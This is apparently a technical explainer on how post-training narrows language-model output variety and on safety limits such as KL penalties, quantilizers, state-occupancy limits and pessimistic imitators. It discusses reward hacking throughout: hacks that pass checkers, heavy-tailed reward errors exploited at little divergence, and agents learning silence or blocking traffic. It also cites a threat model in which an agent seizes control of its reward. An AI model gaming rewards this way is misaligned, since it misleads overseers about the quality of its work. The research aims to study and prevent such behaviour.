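Not all models lose variety, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some give answers more varied than the data they are meant to match.

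### When training removes variety

Comparing versions of a model from different stages of training gives better evidence about the cause. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Many developers then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers that people or judges have ranked.

Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by Tülu 3 70B. It fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. More than two thirds of the loss came before training on preferences, although DPO then roughly halved the remaining variety. Asking the model for five poems with their probabilities brought variety back to about 30%, so the model could still produce many of the alternatives.

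Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three versions of Olmo 3 across 15 tasks. Think learned to write out its reasoning, Instruct learned to answer directly, and RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The changes are percentages of the base model's variety in meaning:

| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
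|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

Training on a reward therefore need not destroy much variety. Instruct lost more variety in DPO than Think did. Bias in the judges could explain this, because Instruct's preference data included rankings by GPT models. But Think had less variety left to lose, and the two versions differed in their other training data. To isolate typicality bias, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same answers, once with the typicality term in the reward and once without it.

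Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues checked how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, 38% remained, so most of the lost variety had been in wrong answers. On requests with checkable formatting rules, 83% remained, so most of it had been in correct ones.

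## Is likelihood safer as a limit on the agent than as its goal?

A limit is safer in one respect, because an agent that is already close enough to the generative model gains nothing by moving towards its most likely outputs. But a limit keeps the agent close to the model rather than to the people the model learned from. The usual limit, a KL penalty, also lets an agent make a very rare behaviour common while incurring only a small total penalty.

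### The argument for staying close to people

People rarely cause disasters in the course of ordinary work. If a model of human behaviour gives disasters a tiny probability, an agent that stays close to the model should rarely cause one, even when its reward is wrong. Designers don't have to list everything the agent must avoid, because the reward sets the goal and staying close to the model discourages bizarre ways of reaching it.

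Some earlier experiments favour using likelihood as a limit rather than as the goal. Chang and colleagues' simulated drivers became more realistic with a KL penalty but hardly changed with a likelihood reward from the same model. CALIF, which only keeps likelihood within a range, avoided the repetition that a direct likelihood bonus caused.

A KL penalty is high when the agent often does something that the model rarely does, and infinite when the model gives that behaviour zero probability. A limit on the plain difference between probabilities would be much weaker. With a limit of 10 percentage points, the agent could spend 10% of its time doing something no person ever does.

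### A penalty as a Bayesian update

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the optimum under a KL penalty as an updated belief. The reference model is the prior, exp(R/b) is the evidence from a reward R with a penalty of weight b, and the trained policy is the posterior. For example, developers who want a model to stop swearing can set the evidence to 0 for replies that contain a swear word and 1 for all others. The posterior then gives replies with swear words zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. A model trained only to maximise a reward for not swearing could repeat one polite sentence forever. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same equivalence to everything an agent does over an episode.

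Answers with equal rewards therefore keep their relative probabilities. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses this to prove that, at the optimum for any one prompt, training does not change the share of hacks among the answers a checker accepts. Suppose the checker accepts 10% of the reference model's answers and 2% of those are hacks. If training raises acceptance to 90%, hacks are still 2% of accepted answers, but they rise from 0.2% to 1.8% of all answers.

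Real training may not reach this optimum, because changing a network's response to one prompt also changes its responses to others. Moya and colleagues simulated a small policy with shared parameters and no KL penalty. Hacks made up 30% of accepted answers at the start and earned the same reward as correct answers, yet their share grew, and correctness rose and then fell.

The route to the optimum also affects the result of training, in ways the formula for the optimum can't explain. If developers train with a KL penalty of b, make the result the new reference model and train again, k rounds should in theory have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of b/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that both procedures earned similar rewards from the reward model, but resetting the reference gave significantly higher true reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models*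 (2023) cites evidence that an explicit penalty gives no higher true reward than stopping training at the same KL divergence.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter limit, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantilizer takes a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected reward. It then picks at random from the best fraction f (the top 10% if f = 0.1), weighted by how common each action is.

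Discarding 90% of the probability and rescaling the rest makes each remaining action ten times as probable, so the expected harm rises at most tenfold, or by a factor of 1/f if the quantilizer keeps a fraction f of the probability. If one ordinary action in 10,000 is disastrous, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster with each choice. This holds even if every disastrous action is in the top 10%, and nobody has to know which actions are disastrous.

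A KL limit gives no such assurance. Making every chosen action ten times as probable produces a KL divergence of log 10 = 2.3 nats. Under a KL limit of 2.3 nats, an agent could take the one-in-10,000 action 32% of the time. This is possible because KL divergence averages the log of the ratio between an action's new and original probabilities, while a quantilizer caps that ratio for every action. If the reward has a fixed range, the optimal policy under a KL penalty also has a capped ratio. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of b, the cap is e^(1/b), which is 10 at b = 0.43 but about 22,000 at b = 0.1.

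*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out when the guarantee holds. Suppose the reward omits some harms, and the demonstrators cause an average of 1 point of hidden harm per action. If the top 10% of their actions earn 50 points on average, a quantilizer that chooses from them guarantees at least 50 − 1/0.1 = 40 points of true value. If the top 1% earn 60 on average, choosing from those guarantees only 60 − 1/0.01 = −40.

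The reward must overstate true value, or understate it by no more than a known amount. If it can omit benefits of any size, large hidden benefits in some demonstrations can offset large hidden harms in others, so the average demonstration looks harmless. Selecting the top 10% might then keep the harms and discard the benefits. Carey shows that only plain imitation has a guarantee in this case.

In Carey's experiments, quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring human attempts at three tasks with misleading rewards. Agents trained to maximise those rewards all exploited them. One, rewarded for leaning forward, fell over instead of hopping. The quantilizers did better than these agents on every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping. That quantilizer learned from the top 1% of demonstrations (f = 0.01), about 38 of 3,835. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat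 worse than imitation, even in a pinball game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, whereas these were networks trained on limited data.

Quantilizers also do badly in repeated decisions, according to MIRI. If an agent quantilizes each of ten decisions with f = 0.1, a particular sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as probable. Treating the whole plan as one choice keeps the factor at ten, but the agent must then sample and rank whole plans. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proposes choosing at random among high-reward states instead. In a simple setting where the agent can stay in any state it chooses and at most 0.1% of states report false rewards, the agent's average loss is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

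*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose f, since lowering f seems to improve performance until the quantilizer suddenly fails. A reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter describes training a quantilizer as an open problem. Drawing N answers from a model and keeping the highest-scoring one approximates a quantilizer without any training. This method can only choose from the answers it has drawn, so no answer becomes more than N times as probable as it was under the model.

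### Close to the model but far from the person

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can be close to a model without being close to the people the model imitates, even if the model is close to those people by the measure used in training. Suppose a person never does a certain thing, but a model of that person does it 1% of the time. KL(person || model), the divergence that ordinary training reduces, is only about 0.01. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from the person, KL(agent || person), is infinite.

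An agent can also amplify a small error in the model. If the model gives a behaviour a probability of one in a million, doing it every time gives a total divergence of log 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, this averages 0.014 nats per token, which looks like almost no change. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

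Their theorem shows why a careful imitator would leave probability on such behaviour. It assumes an ideal Bayesian learner that considers every computable explanation of a person's actions and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of code. For each program that fits the data, there is another that acts identically until some event happens for the first time and then pursues high reward. The data can't distinguish the two, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second program has at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, of the first one's weight. (The real number of bits depends on how complicated the reward and the event are.)

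When the event happens, an agent can follow the high-reward policy for the rest of its life while its total KL divergence stays within this fixed number of bits. More data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep turning up. Cohen and colleagues assume rather than prove that high reward is dangerous, because an advanced agent might get the most reward by taking control of how people reward it.

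No computer can run the learner in the theorem, so the researchers tested the main idea on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a 256-token conversation, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was how positive the student's replies were in sentiment, as scored by another model. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the researchers capped the agent's total KL divergence from it at 10 or 20 nats.

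With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each of its empty replies counted as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted silence, much as a repeated phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. With a limit of 10 nats, the agents moved towards silence less reliably.

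Under a cap of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 keeps answering a student with silence, so the agents probably diverged more from people than from Mixtral. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same 20-nat cap, a larger share of the teacher's turns were empty, although the divergence per token was lower. The experiment supports the claim that agents can amplify simple behaviour with little divergence from the reference model. It doesn't test whether the best policies for a given reward are usually simple, because silence was simple for other reasons.

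Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible model of the person it imitates. If three models give an action probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and 0, the imitator gives it 0. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If one of the plausible models is correct, a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that, under its assumptions, the imitator's total divergence from the person over t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step shrinks to zero.

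The pessimistic imitator is also impossible to compute exactly. A few separately trained networks might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the networks might all leave out the same possibility. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to the reward instead. When choosing among several answers, its method subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer whose reward estimate is uncertain.

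### When reward errors are extreme

Even with a perfectly trustworthy reference model, a KL penalty can fail if the reward is occasionally far too high. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as true value plus an error. Its results depend on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

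Suppose an agent wants to add at least 10 to its average reward by finding errors. It can aim for errors of at least 1,000 in 1% of its attempts, or errors of at least a million in 0.001% of them. The table gives the KL cost for a heavy tail, where the reference model meets an error above t with probability 1/t², and for a light tail, where the probability is e⁻ᵗ:

| Size of error | How often the agent needs it | Cost, heavy tail | Cost, light tail |
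|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the error has a heavy tail, the agent can make the penalty arbitrarily small by seeking larger errors less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then get arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the reference model, while being no more useful than it. If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

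They looked for heavy tails in two reward models for language, mainly by scoring tens of thousands of random or generated texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring texts found one so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13.4 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. This failure therefore seems unlikely with these models, although the search covered a tiny share of possible texts.

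Training on reward models often harms quality even when their errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because errors and true value aren't independent, so features that wrongly raise a reward model's score also make answers worse. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the damage from reward errors grows as the KL penalty weakens. Combining several reward models helps, but not with errors they share.

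The heavy-tailed failure can't happen if the reward has an upper limit. Log-probabilities of text and ratings from 1 to 10 have such a limit, but log-densities of continuous movements may not.

### Limiting where the agent ends up

A robot, unlike a chatbot that writes a single reply, can do great harm through a long series of ordinary-looking actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a program that controls insulin doses for people with diabetes. Its reward includes the cost of insulin, so it learns to give slightly less than the reference policy each time. Every dose looks normal, but blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw et al. prove that almost no limit on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward in such settings. They therefore limit the agent's occupancy measure, which is how often it reaches each state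 or each combination of state and action.

They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence. To compute χ², they divide the agent's probability by the reference's, average this ratio over the agent's behaviour, and subtract 1. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, and the logarithm grows much more slowly than the ratio itself. For the heavy-tailed errors in the table above, χ² is about 100 in both rows, so the agent can no longer reduce the divergence by seeking larger errors less often. Kwa and colleagues point out that switching from actions to states would not fix KL's weakness by itself.

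Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the stand-in reward has a correlation of r with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [stand-in gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

For a single decision, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 makes each action it can choose ten times as probable, so χ² is 10 − 1 = 9. If the stand-in scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.9, the square root is 1.31 and the true gain is at least 0.49. With r = 0.8, the square root is 1.80, which is more than 1.75, so the formula no longer guarantees any gain.

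They tested the limits on simulated tasks where the stand-in reward was known to mislead. In traffic, for example, rewarding average speed taught self-driving cars to block the slip road so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. The table gives the true reward, and higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood sugar (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
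| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Stand-in reward, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL limit on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² limit on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Limiting states helped most in the blood sugar test, where limiting actions did not improve on the reference policy. In the traffic test, limiting states had only a small advantage, and a χ² limit on states alone did worse than one on actions. In a chatbot test, where limits on states and actions are equivalent, the two divergences gave similar results (16.94 for χ² and 16.81 for KL). The result was 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no limit.

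These figures are for the best strength of each limit, which the researchers found by checking the true reward. In practice nobody would have the true reward, although the χ² limits on states and actions also worked over a wider range of strengths. The agents' occupancy measures have no simple formula, so the researchers used a classifier to estimate the divergence. The guarantee holds only if that estimate is good.

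Such a limit needs a reasonably good reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a poor reference policy caps performance, while weakening the penalty for departing from it lets the agent exploit the reward again. *GARDO* (2025), which trains image generators, notes that the penalty is needed only where the stand-in reward ranks images wrongly, and applies it selectively.

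### Variety under a KL penalty

A KL penalty prevents total collapse onto one output, but it may still leave very little variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that under common settings the optimum itself has little variety, so better training would only bring the agent closer to it.

Small differences in reward are one cause. If the reference model gives two answers the same probability and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, a typical weight of b = 0.001 makes the first answer e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as probable as the second. Even when rewards are equal, a rare correct answer stays just as rare relative to other correct answers at every value of b.

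Reversing the KL divergence doesn't solve the problem, although people often expect KL(reference || policy) to preserve variety. The optimum then becomes

q(x) = b r(x) / (Λ − R(x))

where r is the reference model and the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, if they are the only two, this leaves the second with 0.5% of the probability. That is far more than under the usual penalty, but still very little. Answers with equal rewards again keep their original relative probabilities.

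GX-Chen and colleagues' correction, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every answer above a chosen quality threshold. It picks the good answer z that the reference model finds most probable, then gives every good answer x the reward

R(z) + b [log r(z) − log r(x)]

Multiplying r(x) by the exponential of this reward divided by b gives the same result for every good answer, so all of them become equally probable. The three equally funny jokes, which started at 50%, 30% and 20%, each have a probability of one third at the new optimum. Among good answers, MARA gives a higher reward to the less likely ones, which is the opposite of what a likelihood reward does.

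In a simple test, Qwen2.5-3B earned a reward for writing either 1 or 2. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended up producing only one number, while many runs with MARA produced both about equally often. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model preferred. Any that settled on 2 must have done so by chance during training, since the optimum still favours 1.

The gains were less clear on realistic tasks. The next table compares versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained on chat requests. A reward model not used in training scored the answers, and the last two columns measure the variety of answers to the same request:

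| Training | Score | Distinct kinds of answer | Variety in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA produced better-scoring answers of more distinct kinds, but it did not restore the lost variety in meaning. On one drug-molecule search task, it raised the average number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 but did not clearly increase their structural variety.

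MARA also removes one of the protections of a KL penalty. Suppose a checker accepts a hack that the reference model produces once in a million answers. Under an ordinary penalty, the hack stays just as rare relative to correct answers. MARA's optimum makes it as probable as the most common correct answer, although training can move towards this only after the hack has appeared in a sample. The higher scores from a separate reward model are mild evidence that MARA didn't amplify a hack in the chat test. MARA is therefore safer when the checker is reliable than when the KL penalty is meant to compensate for the checker's mistakes.

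### Guarantees with an imperfect model

A quantilizer's guarantee holds even if its model of people is inaccurate, but the 1/f bound then applies to how often the model itself causes harm. Developers can estimate this rate by sampling. If 30,000 samples contain no harm, they can be 95% confident that the model causes harm less than once in 10,000 attempts, which means a quantilizer with f = 0.1 would cause it less than once in 1,000. For a KL limit of 2.3 nats to guarantee the same, the model would have to give harm a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too low to confirm by testing. The sampling estimate also covers only situations like those sampled, while Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about new ones.

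The rule that impossible behaviour stays impossible also holds, but it excludes almost nothing in language models. They normally give every token some probability, so the rule applies only to outputs that developers have blocked.

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound compares the agent with the reference policy, so it holds even if that policy imitates people badly. To use the bound, someone who can judge true value has to check enough of the reference policy's behaviour to estimate the correlation. That is much easier than judging everything an agent might do, but rare harms may not show up in the sample.

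Only something like the pessimistic imitator still guarantees that the agent stays close to real people's behavior. That guarantee holds only if one of the plausible models is correct and people are available to help whenever the models disagree.
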